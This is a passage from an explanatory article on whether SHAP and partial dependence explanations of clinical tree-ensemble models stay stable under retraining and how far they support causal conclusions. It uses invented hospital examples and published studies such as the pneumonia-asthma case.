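On the breast cancer data, a random forest had a stability of 0.922, almost the same as DASH. In the simulation at correlation 0.9, its stability was 0.978, but its agreement on the top five inputs was only 0.375, against 0.863 for DASH. High stability over all 50 inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the first few lines of an explanation will stay the same.

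### When the predicted risk changes too

In the examples with creatinine and urea, the prediction stayed the same. Often retraining changes the prediction as well, especially if the training data are small. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend measuring this as follows:

1. Record the original model's prediction for every patient in the training data.
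2. Draw a random sample of the same size with replacement (a bootstrap sample).
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on that sample, including any tuning or selection of inputs.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

The instability of patient i's prediction is then

(1/B) × Σ |p_bi − p_i|,

where p_i is the original prediction, p_bi is the prediction from bootstrap model b, and B is the number of bootstrap models. Step 3 matters because tuning can add a lot of instability. If the team tuned the original model but reuses its settings in every bootstrap model, the result will look too stable.

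Riley and Collins applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. They trained a random forest with default settings to predict death within 30 days from seven inputs, using 752 patients, 53 of whom died. The average instability was 0.047. A patient with an original risk of 0.10 could receive any risk from 0 to 0.50 from the bootstrap forests, and patients with original risks of 0.60 or more could receive almost any risk. Limiting the trees to three levels of splits reduced the average instability to 0.019.

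SHAP values must change when a prediction changes this much. About 7% of patients in the trial died, so the SHAP values for a prediction of 0.10 add up to roughly 0.03, while those for a prediction of 0.50 add up to roughly 0.43. Riley and Collins conclude that explaining a model with unstable predictions is "futile", especially for individuals, and that SHAP and LIME explanations of it will probably be misleading.

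Explaining an unstable prediction is not a sound way to tell a patient why their risk is high, because another equally reasonable model might not predict a high risk at all. The explanation can still help developers find faults in the model. If it shows that a forest relies on an administrative code entered after the patient's death, the developers need to know, however unstable the prediction is.

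A patient's prediction can stay stable when the model is trained again even though its explanation changes. Riley and Collins note that models trained on different bootstrap samples can use different inputs from a closely related set and still give similar predictions. A hospital therefore has to check the stability of predictions and explanations separately.

More recent work on predictions has mostly used other kinds of model. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained neural networks and logistic regressions 100 times on simulated data and on GUSTO-I. They found that changing only a neural network's random seed could shift a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new training set. Overall performance hardly differed between runs, so the usual accuracy figures would not have revealed the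 problem. A random forest also depends on a seed. Growing more trees reduces that part of the variation, but not the part that comes from having a limited sample of patients.

The data a hospital uses to update its model can also affect how stable the predictions are. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) simulated successive updates of a model that predicts weeks with severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions overall, while retraining on only the latest batch made them markedly more arbitrary. The model was a logistic regression and the study did not examine explanations, but a hospital faces the same choice of data whenever it updates a tree ensemble.

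### SHAP values across bootstrap models

*Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) provides direct evidence on explanations. Matijevic and Yau trained neural networks on bootstrap samples from GUSTO-I, SUPPORT (a study of 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients) and the Framingham Heart Study, then computed SHAP values for 20 of the networks. In all three datasets, SHAP values varied between networks, and the variation had long tails because different networks relied on different inputs.

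The Framingham model had only six inputs, including systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which are closely related. These two ranked first and second in one network but at the bottom in some others. The rankings again describe each network across the whole cohort, not its prediction for a single patient, and neural networks may well vary more than forests.

Matijevic and Yau also trained a single network to stay close to the predictions of the bootstrap networks. They compared its SHAP values for individual patients with those of an ordinary network, across all patients and inputs. The rank correlation was 0.92 for Framingham and 0.86 for GUSTO-I, but only 0.53 for SUPPORT. This suggests that explanations for many predictions can differ considerably between two networks trained for the same task. The correlations don't show how often a patient's leading input changed.

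They argue that averaging the predictions of many networks makes them stable but less interpretable, because the networks use the inputs in different ways. This objection would apply to every random forest, since its trees also differ. It seems too strong, because averaging the members' SHAP values gives an exact explanation of the averaged prediction. The members' disagreement matters if the hospital wants to know whether the explanation would be the same with only one member.

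### Stable for the cohort or for the patient?

In some studies, the most important inputs hardly change when the model is retrained. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. They retrained each model 20 times on different splits of the data and compared the top five inputs. The average Jaccard overlap, where 1 means identical lists, was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a baseline neural network.

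This is encouraging for tree ensembles, but the lists ranked inputs by their average absolute SHAP value over 100 shipments, so they don't show whether the explanation of any single shipment stayed the same. The lists from different kinds of model also overlapped much less, by 0.44 on average, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, combine SHAP with a stability analysis in a study of 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes. Their stated aim is to find the predictors of readmission that are consistently important. This is also a question about the cohort, so a consistent list of predictors would not show that a particular patient's explanation is stable.

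Cohort averages can hide large changes for individual patients. Suppose a cohort has equal numbers of older and younger patients, and creatinine's SHAP value has an average size of 0.15 among the older patients and 0.05 among the younger ones. If retraining swaps these figures, the cohort average stays at 0.10 and creatinine keeps its place in the ranking, but a typical older patient's attribution falls by two-thirds.

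The breast cancer study includes one measure based on individual patients. For each patient, Caraker and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of an input's SHAP value across the models in DASH, then averaged this over patients and divided by the input's average importance. The result was about 0.9 to 1.0 for the three most important inputs, so a patient's SHAP value typically varied between models by nearly as much as the input's average importance, even though the averaged ranking had a stability of 0.925.

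That figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary retraining, because DASH is designed to select models that use different inputs. It is still the clearest reason in these studies not to treat a stable cohort ranking as evidence about one patient.

### Averaging over models

Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models reduces the effect of arbitrary choices between related inputs, but not the effect of a limited sample of patients. In one simulation, Caraker and colleagues varied the data and the training seeds separately. For the best single model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data for 38%. Averaging with DASH reduced the model's share to 16% and raised the data's share to 74%.

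Averaging also worked less well when the outcome depended on curved relationships and interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for the best single model, 0.857 with averaging over seeds and 0.887 with DASH. The researchers suggest that the models had learned different interactions, so they differed in more than which related input they used.

The average may also explain a different model from the one the hospital uses. If the hospital still uses the first invented ensemble, the averaged explanation gives urea 0.0875, although that ensemble ignores urea. In real data, the averaged attributions may not add up to the risk on the doctor's screen. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend DASH for auditing the model in use. A hospital that shows doctors averaged explanations should also use the models' average prediction, on the same output scale, so that the explanation and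 the prediction belong to the same model.

### Grouping related inputs

Averaging makes the attributions more stable, but age then ranks first for the invented patient because creatinine and urea split the attribution for kidney function. Treating the two measurements as one group avoids this.

| | Age | Creatinine and urea together |
|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Second ensemble | 0.125 | 0.175 |
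| Average of the two | 0.125 | 0.175 |

The analyst can add the SHAP values of the measurements in the group, or treat the group as a single input when computing SHAP values. The two methods agree here, but they can differ if the group interacts with other inputs. Treating the group as one input also avoids running the model on patients with impossible combinations of these measurements.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting closely related inputs as a group instead of ranking them separately. In a companion paper, they prove that when inputs are closely related, no ranking from a single model can at once be faithful to that model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. For example, a faithful ranking puts creatinine above urea for one of the invented ensembles and below it for the other, so a stable ranking has to leave the pair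 unordered.

Grouping hides which measurement the model uses, and a doctor may need to know this. If the laboratory changes its creatinine test, for example, only the first ensemble's predictions are at risk. The display could show "kidney function: 0.175" to the doctor and keep the separate values for the people who maintain the model. Someone also has to choose the groups before looking at the patient's results, because a group defined afterwards could combine whichever inputs make the explanation look convincing.

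### What the intervals cover

An interval around an attribution is useful only if readers know what could vary within it. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far a patient's SHAP values could move if a few more patients with unknown outcomes joined the training data. The splits stay fixed and only the leaf values change. If a leaf contains N patients, n of whom had the complication, adding m patients with unknown outcomes gives a value between

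n / (N + m) and (n + m) / (N + m).

When the splits are fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so the method can find the lowest and highest possible attribution by placing the extra patients in the leaves where they have the greatest effect.

In the version of Tree 1 trained on 400 patients, the leaf for older patients with raised creatinine contains 100 patients, 70 of whom had the complication. The invented patient's SHAP value for creatinine in this tree is 0.15. If two patients with unknown outcomes were added anywhere in the tree without changing its splits, this value would stay within the narrow range of 0.145 to 0.152. But if retraining made the tree split on urea instead of creatinine, creatinine's value would be 0.

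Zhu and colleagues compared their intervals with the results of retraining for individual cases. They retrained forests on 100 bootstrap samples in four datasets, three of them medical, and recorded the range of each case's SHAP values. Inputs with wider intervals generally also varied more under retraining, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. Some of this agreement may occur because inputs with large attributions can vary more under both methods. The correlations also don't show that the intervals were wide enough to contain the retrained values.

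The intervals can still help a reader decide how much of a ranking to trust. For one patient whom a single tree classified as not having diabetes, the intervals for glucose and body mass index overlapped, but both were clearly separate from the interval for age. A reader can safely conclude that glucose and body mass index mattered most, but not which of the two mattered more. In forests, the intervals tended to be wider for predictions near 0.5, where a doctor is most likely to want an explanation.

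Confidence intervals for SHAP usually don't measure how much one patient's explanation would change if the model were trained again. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) derive intervals for an input's average absolute or squared SHAP value over a population. These intervals concern the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, not the behaviour of one trained model. They mention an existing method for a single set of input values, but it needs stronger smoothness assumptions and its estimates become precise more slowly as the data grow.

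Their method assumes that mixing one patient's values with another's produces combinations that could occur in the population. That assumption fails for creatinine and urea in the invented hospital, so the confidence interval is unavailable in the case where two equally accurate models disagree most.

Partial dependence curves can also have bands. In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on 100 bootstrap samples of survey responses from 34,646 adults. They plotted the average curve with a band containing the middle 95% of the curves. A narrow band means that the forests give similar average predictions at each value of the input. The researchers point out that the band does not measure uncertainty in individual predictions.

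An analyst can get a band for one patient by drawing that patient's ICE curve from every retrained model. If the patient's creatinine were normal, the first invented ensemble would predict a risk of 0.20 and the second 0.60. If urea were normal too, both would predict 0.20.

| Interval or band | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap range of predictions (Riley and Collins) | One patient's predicted risk when the whole model-building process is repeated on new samples | Changes in the reasons for the same risk |
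| Interval-valued SHAP (Zhu and colleagues) | One patient's attributions when a few cases with unknown outcomes are added | Changes in the trees' splits |
| Confidence interval for average SHAP (Whitehouse and colleagues) | An input's average importance in the population | Any one patient's attribution |
| Band around partial dependence (Cavus and colleagues) | The average curve across retrained forests | Any one patient's curve |

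Riley and Collins call their ranges stability intervals and avoid the term "confidence interval", which implies that a true value probably lies inside the range. If a fault in the hospital's records affects all the bootstrap models, the range can be narrow and wrong. The range also applies only to the population that supplied the training data.

The most direct way to check one patient's explanation is to compute the patient's SHAP values from each bootstrap model, using the same background patients every time. The analyst can then report a range for each input and for each group of related inputs. If retraining only switched the invented model between using creatinine and using urea, each measurement's value would range from 0 to 0.175, but the pair's total would stay at 0.175. With real data, the total would also vary, because retraining would change the leaf values and the other splits.

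## What these explanations can and cannot show about causes

Suppose a hospital retrains its model many times, and raised creatinine always contributes most to a patient's predicted risk. The explanation is stable, but it doesn't show that lowering the patient's creatinine would prevent a complication. Examining the model can show that raised creatinine increases the predicted risk, but not whether it causes the complication, because that depends on the patient's body and treatment.

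### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

We can find what causes a model's output by experiment because we control the inputs, and interventional SHAP is causal in this limited sense. For the brain-scan study *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* (2025), such an experiment would mean enlarging one brain region in the data while leaving the others unchanged, which nobody can do to a person.

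*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates the difference with students' grades. If studying longer raises grades, a teacher can use grades to predict how long students studied. Entering a higher grade into the teacher's model raises the predicted hours, but giving a student extra points doesn't change how long the student studied.

Sarpong and Commey list claims, taken from published papers, that no standard attribution method supports without strong additional assumptions. One is that an input with a larger attribution is more important for the underlying phenomenon. To draw conclusions about the disease from the prediction model, researchers need a separate, explicitly stated causal model.

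### Confounders

A confounder influences both an input and the outcome. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer care. Targeted drugs often improve survival, but doctors prescribe them more often to patients with advanced disease, who are more likely to die anyway. The following numbers are invented.

| Stage of cancer | Share of all patients | Share given the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
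|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Advanced | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The drug lowers the risk of death at both stages. But most patients who receive it have advanced disease, so 33% of them die, compared with 18% of those who don't receive it. A model that uses the drug but not the stage would predict 0.33 with the drug and 0.18 without it. These predictions are correct on average, and the drug's SHAP value for a treated patient is correctly positive. But a doctor who took this to mean the drug was harmful and stopped it would cause more deaths.

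Adding the stage to the model helps, but the result depends on the form of SHAP. For a treated patient with advanced cancer, the prediction is 0.40 and the baseline is 0.255. Interventional SHAP gives the drug −0.04, which has the right sign. Conditional SHAP gives it +0.03, because patients who take the drug are more likely to have advanced disease.

The same problem occurs in real data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used boosted trees to build an additive model of 30-day readmission, whose terms can be read without SHAP. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.93, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including several for cancer and one for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. Together they more than tripled the odds of readmission. Stopping the nausea drug would be unlikely to keep this patient out of hospital. The doses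 suggest a cancer that is not responding well to treatment, but Caruana and colleagues leave such inferences to human experts because their model is not causal.

In both examples, the drug partly stands in for disease severity. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn more generally that a high SHAP value may come from an unmeasured factor for which the input is only a proxy.

### Mediators

A mediator is a factor through which a cause acts on the outcome. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and a model's inputs include both whether the patient takes the drug and the patient's current blood pressure. Once the model has the blood pressure, the drug adds no information, so the model does not use it. Interventional SHAP gives the drug 0, and the patient's ICE curve for the drug is flat. Both results describe the model correctly. But if a doctor stopped the drug because of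 them, the patient's blood pressure would rise, increasing the risk of a stroke.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, used gradient boosting to predict live births from 7,773 egg retrieval cycles in fertility treatment. Female age had the largest average absolute SHAP value (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451). Age probably affects the chance of a birth partly through embryo quality. Because the model has embryo quality as an input, the value for age can leave out much of that effect, so the two figures don't show how much age matters overall.

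The embryo score also includes a treatment decision. The score is 3 when one high-quality embryo is transferred and 5 when two are. If a patient's score of 5 raises the prediction, the reason could be the embryos' quality, the decision to transfer two, or both.

### Consequences of the disease

Models that detect a disease often rely on its effects. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although the doctor told them not to. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the blood glucose reading is

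glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise.

High glucose gets a positive attribution, although here it is a result of diabetes, not a cause. The attribution for breakfast is more misleading. What patients eat that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but a high carbohydrate intake gets a negative attribution, as if it protected them.

The reason is that breakfast can also raise glucose. Before noise, the formula gives a reading of 135 both for a patient without diabetes who ate 125 units of carbohydrate and for a patient with diabetes who ate 25. Given the amount of noise in the simulation, a patient with this reading almost certainly has diabetes if they ate the small breakfast and almost certainly doesn't if they ate the large one. Statisticians call glucose a collider because diabetes and breakfast both affect it. Comparing patients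 with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

High creatinine is largely a result of poor kidney function in this case. A treatment that removed creatinine from the blood without helping the kidneys would lower the invented model's prediction but might do nothing for the patient.

### Treatment already given

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat outside hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A simpler rule-based system, trained on the same kind of data, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

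The pattern was real. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it, but decided not to use the networks because it couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns they contained.

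Invented numbers make the danger clear. Suppose every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and nobody else does.

| | Would die without intensive care | Die under the hospital's current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 15% | 5% |
| Other patients | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on this hospital's records predicts a risk of death of 0.05 for patients with asthma and 0.10 for the rest. If 10% of patients have asthma, the baseline is 0.095 and asthma's SHAP value is −0.045 for a patient who has it. The model's predictions and the explanation are both correct. But if the hospital treats patients with asthma as low-risk and stops sending them to intensive care, 150 in 1,000 will die instead of 50. A model trained on records from after the change would give asthma a SHAP value of +0.045, although the disease is the same.

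Under the old practice, asthma arguably did lower the risk of death, because it led to better care. But a doctor deciding where to send a patient needs to know the effect of intensive care, which the SHAP value for asthma doesn't measure.

Adding intensive care as an input wouldn't help. In the training data, asthma and intensive care always occur together, so a tree could split on either. If it splits on intensive care, removing it raises the prediction from 0.05 to 0.10. If it splits on asthma, the prediction stays at 0.05. Neither tree gives the correct 0.15, because no patient with asthma went without intensive care.

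Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. Their additive model again lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

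Experts can delete or redraw the asthma term in an additive model, but a random forest has no single term to edit, since splits on asthma may occur in hundreds of trees. Even in an additive model, deleting the term only partly fixes the problem. In the invented hospital, it would raise the prediction for patients with asthma to roughly the average of 0.095, still well below 0.15.

Intensive care may not be the only reason for the pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account by Caruana, suggests that people with asthma also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If so, they would keep part of their advantage without intensive care, but the records alone wouldn't be enough to determine how much.

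Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions until someone repairs it. Insurers want to know what will happen under usual care, which is what the model predicts.

### Patterns created by the records

An association can also come from the way staff order tests and write notes. In the pneumonia data, a code of 0 for blood urea nitrogen meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors often skip the test when a patient looks healthy. Skipping it for a sick patient would lower the predicted risk without making the patient safer.

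*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying example from a boosted-tree model. A language model rated the severity of patients' symptoms from clinical notes, and the boosted trees then predicted the severity of one symptom from the others. SHAP showed that more severe anxiety and self-harm lowered the predicted severity of suicidal thoughts.

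According to the study, the likely reason is that clinicians emphasize different symptoms when they write up complex visits. Some levels of severity were also rare in the data, which made the model for suicidal thoughts less stable. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them directly. Anyone who read the SHAP values as causal might find severe anxiety reassuring in a patient at risk of suicide.

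### When partial dependence is a causal effect

With the right inputs, a partial dependence curve can show a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie start from the observation that its formula is the same as back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects from data without a trial. Back-door adjustment estimates the average outcome if everyone had the value x as

Σ P(c) × average outcome among patients with value x and other characteristics c,

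where the sum runs over all combinations c and P(c) is the share of patients with each. Partial dependence averages the model's predictions over the same combinations, so the two are equal if the model gives the correct average outcome for each one.

In the cancer example, half of the patients are at each stage. With stage in the model, the partial dependence is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.225 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30 without it. The difference of −0.075 is the drug's true average effect, because stage is the only confounder. The simple comparison of 33% and 18% had the wrong sign because the treated and untreated groups had different mixes of stages.

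A causal reading needs the following conditions:

- The model's predictions are close to the true average outcomes, including for combinations that are rare in the data.
- The input of interest does not affect any of the other inputs.
- The other inputs block every back-door path between the input and the outcome.
- Similar patients with different values of the input exist, unlike in the asthma example.

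A back-door path is a chain of causal links that starts with an arrow into the input and ends at the outcome, whichever way the other arrows point. Stage influences both the drug and death, so the path from the drug to death through stage is a back-door path. Including stage in the model blocks it. A collider, by contrast, blocks a path when it is left out of the model, and including it or one of its consequences can open the path.

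Most risk models fail these conditions for at least some inputs, because developers tend to include every variable that improves accuracy. Those variables include mediators and consequences of disease, which break the second condition, and sometimes colliders, which can break the third. Important confounders may still be missing, such as how ill the patient looked to the doctor who chose the treatment.

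The conditions also apply to each input separately. In a fertility model, age confounds the effect of embryo quality, so including age helps us estimate that effect. But embryo quality mediates part of age's effect, so including embryo quality hides that part. One model can therefore give a sound causal curve for one input and a misleading curve for another.

If the model includes mediators, the curves may still show a direct effect, the effect that remains when the mediators stay fixed. Zhao and Hastie use house prices in 506 areas around Boston as an example. Prices were generally higher farther from the main employment centres. But the ICE curves of a random forest fell as distance increased, so if two areas were otherwise alike, the closer one had the higher predicted price. Zhao and Hastie suggest that living near the centre is itself attractive, but that other features of inner-city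 areas, such as crime, lower prices. Neither result is wrong, but someone choosing between two similar areas needs the direct effect, because the total effect includes everything else that changes with distance.

### Why one patient's curve needs more

Even when a partial dependence curve shows the correct average effect, one patient's ICE curve may show the wrong effect for that patient, because errors for different kinds of patients can cancel out in the average. Zhao and Hastie add that an ICE curve gives the expected outcome only if the input being varied affects none of the other inputs. Otherwise, the curve holds constant some inputs that would change in the real patient.

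Even if all the conditions hold, the ICE curve describes only the average for patients with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 100 patients with advanced cancer have identical records, and the drug would lower the number of deaths from 50 to 40. It might save 10 patients and harm nobody, or save 25 and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived. The ICE curve is the same in both cases, and even a perfect trial couldn't distinguish them, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

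*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) explains that a causal statement about one individual requires a causal model that includes factors the data do not record. Analysts must infer the individual's values for those factors from what they did observe. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 10 points higher than the causal model predicts from age and weight, the analyst keeps those 10 points when calculating what the patient's blood pressure would be at a lower weight. That calculation relies on the causal model being right, which data from this one patient can't confirm.

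### A simulation with known causes

Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, tested SHAP on simulated data, where they knew the true cause of every outcome. The data followed 100,000 people from birth to age 16 who could experience three kinds of adversity each year, labelled Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic. Twelve rules determined who later became ill. The researchers trained four neural networks, logistic regression and XGBoost on each rule. XGBoost was the only tree ensemble, so the results mostly concern neural networks.

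SHAP worked well for simple rules. Under one rule, illness depended on a weighted sum of Loss events, with more weight on events at younger ages. The SHAP plots showed Loss as the only important input, with larger values for early events. Under another rule, a person became ill if the first Dynamic event came before the first Loss event. SHAP values for two individuals matched this rule reasonably well, but the plots for the whole population did not show the order of events.

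The results were worse when an SES event could cancel the effect of this order. One neural network gave negative SHAP values to all of an ill person's Dynamic events, although under the rule an extra Dynamic event can never prevent illness. XGBoost gave some of them positive values and others negative ones. Coupland and colleagues also count credit for later Dynamic events as an error, since only the first one matters under the rule. This seems too strict, because if SHAP replaced the first event with a background value, a later one could take its place.

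In ranking people by their risk of this outcome, the network scored a perfect 1.00 and XGBoost scored 0.999. Accurate predictions therefore didn't guarantee that SHAP would reveal the rule, even though the data included every relevant input. The evidence on individuals comes from plots of a few simulated people, so it doesn't show how often SHAP fails this way.

### Adding causal knowledge to an explanation

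Several methods improve on ordinary explanations by using causal knowledge that the analyst supplies. Causal Shapley values, from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the usual Shapley formula but change how unknown inputs are filled in. The method imagines setting the known inputs in the real world, and lets the unknown inputs respond if the known ones affect them:

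v(S) = average of f if we set the inputs in S to the patient's values.

In the invented hospital, urea always matches creatinine because both depend on the kidneys. Setting urea to a different value wouldn't change creatinine, so urea gets no credit. If the hospital instead recorded chronic kidney disease, and the disease always matched raised creatinine, the disease would get credit for causing creatinine to rise, even though no split in the model uses it.

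| Additional input | Age | Creatinine | Additional input's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea, which shares a cause with creatinine | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Kidney disease, which causes raised creatinine | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Interventional SHAP would give the first row in both cases, and conditional SHAP would give the second row in both. Causal Shapley values distinguish between the two cases because the analyst has specified what causes what. The method can also split each value into direct and indirect parts, and here the value for kidney disease is entirely indirect.

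The analyst needs only a rough causal order of the inputs and the reason why inputs at the same level are related, not a complete causal diagram. For example, obesity and sleep apnea could share a genetic cause, in which case setting obesity leaves sleep apnea unchanged, or each could make the other worse, in which case setting obesity also changes sleep apnea.

Heskes and colleagues applied causal Shapley values to an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals. Two days, one in October and one in December, had similar predictions and temperatures of about 13°C. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions mostly to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the effect to season, because 13°C is mild for December but not for October.

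Causal dependence plots do something similar for curves. When the analyst changes an input, the software also changes any other inputs that the changed input affects. For the invented patient, removing kidney disease also returns creatinine to normal, so the prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.20. An ordinary ICE curve for kidney disease, which holds creatinine fixed, would be flat. The method needs a causal model with equations for how the inputs affect one another, but that model doesn't need to include the outcome.

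The resulting curve still describes the model's output. Loftus and colleagues simulated graduates' salaries from their parents' income and their schools' funding. Higher parental income raised salaries by increasing school funding, but lowered them when funding was held fixed. A random forest trained on these data showed the opposite direct effect: at fixed funding, predicted salaries rose with income. Income and funding were closely related, so the forest may have attributed part of funding's effect to income. Using the correct causal model of the inputs didn't correct this error.

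Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values explain how inputs are associated with the outcome rather than with the model's output. They treat the other inputs as if someone had set them, which removes the false association that a collider creates. So in the diabetes simulation, breakfast gets no credit. Glucose still gets credit because it is a useful sign of diabetes, so even these values don't measure the effect of changing an input.

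All of these methods require someone to know the causal relationships. *Causal SHAP* (2025) aims to learn them from the data, but data alone often isn't enough to determine the direction of an effect. In the invented hospital, kidney disease and raised creatinine always occur together, so no algorithm could determine from the records which one causes the other.

Brockschmidt and colleagues' method, ConfoundingSHAP, answers a different question. It divides the bias in a comparison between treated and untreated patients among the patients' characteristics. For a set S of characteristics, the remaining bias is

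bias(S) = observed difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients who match on S − true average effect for those patients.

In the cancer example, the difference without matching is 0.15 and the true effect is −0.075, so the bias is 0.225. Stage is the only confounder, so its share of the bias is the whole 0.225, while the share of an unrelated characteristic, such as eye colour, would be 0. By contrast, applying SHAP to estimates of the drug's effect shows which characteristics make patients respond differently. If the drug lowered the risk by the same amount at both stages, stage would have a SHAP value of 0 there, although it would still bias the comparison.

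ConfoundingSHAP estimates the true effect by adjusting for all the recorded characteristics, so it assumes that these include every confounder. It can't reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. A value of zero also doesn't prove that a characteristic adds no bias, since its contributions can cancel out.

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | A rough causal order of the inputs and the reason why those at the same level are related | Each input's total effect on the prediction |
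| Causal dependence plots | A causal model of the inputs | A curve of the prediction as an input and its consequences change |
| cc-Shapley | A causal diagram of the inputs and the outcome | Each input's association with the outcome, without collider bias |
| ConfoundingSHAP | A treatment, an outcome and all confounders, measured before treatment | Each characteristic's share of the bias in a comparison |

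None of these methods would have revealed the danger in the asthma example. Causal Shapley values and causal dependence plots would correctly show that asthma lowers the model's prediction, and cc-Shapley values would show that asthma is associated with fewer deaths. ConfoundingSHAP would need data on patients with asthma who did not go to intensive care, and there were none.

### Finding errors and testing hypotheses

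An explanation can be useful without being causal. Researchers discovered the asthma pattern because they could read a rule and ask doctors about it. Caruana and colleagues found the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain in the same way. They also noticed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because staff had coded all of them as 0. SHAP values from a random forest could prompt the same questions, and a doctor can see that something is wrong without a causal diagram.

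This use can miss errors that match expectations. The asthma pattern attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. If confounding exaggerates the harm of an input that doctors already expect to be harmful, the explanation will seem plausible and probably nobody will question it. Plausible explanations therefore need as much checking as surprising ones.

Explanations can also suggest hypotheses. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026), which uses a random forest for patients with a brain hemorrhage, describes its SHAP results as generating hypotheses rather than confirming biological mechanisms. Zhao and Hastie take the same view of partial dependence and ICE curves, and say these tools should not replace a randomized trial or a carefully designed observational study.

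To test a hypothesis about creatinine, researchers need a treatment that might lower it, because doctors can't set a patient's creatinine directly. They could randomly assign patients aged 75 or over with raised creatinine to receive either extra fluids or usual care, then count the complications in each group. Randomization makes the groups similar apart from chance differences, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. The trial would show whether fluids help such patients on average, but not whether they work by lowering creatinine.

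A trial would often be unethical. For example, no hospital should withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to measure how many would die. Researchers can instead use existing records to imitate the trial they would have liked to run. They decide in advance which patients would have been eligible, which treatments to compare, when to start follow-up and which outcome to measure, and they adjust for confounders recorded before treatment began. *Decoding the genomic symphony* (2025), a review of machine learning for brain disorders, also recommends drawing a causal diagram, defining the effect of interest, examining the assumptions and testing whether the result is robust.

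Answering the asthma question would require records of some patients with asthma who did not go to intensive care, perhaps from hospitals with a different policy. If doctors kept these patients on an ordinary ward because they looked less ill, comparing them with those who went would make intensive care look less effective than it is. If they stayed out because the unit had no free beds, the two groups are more likely to be alike.

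## How clinicians read the explanations and act on them

An explanation can be correct and stable and still lead to a worse decision if the doctor misreads it or trusts the prediction too much. Researchers can only find out whether this happens by studying clinicians as they use explanations, and they rarely do. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% asked health professionals about them. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found 31 evaluations with human users across clinical decision support, typically with small groups of clinicians.

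### Ordering blood with and without SHAP

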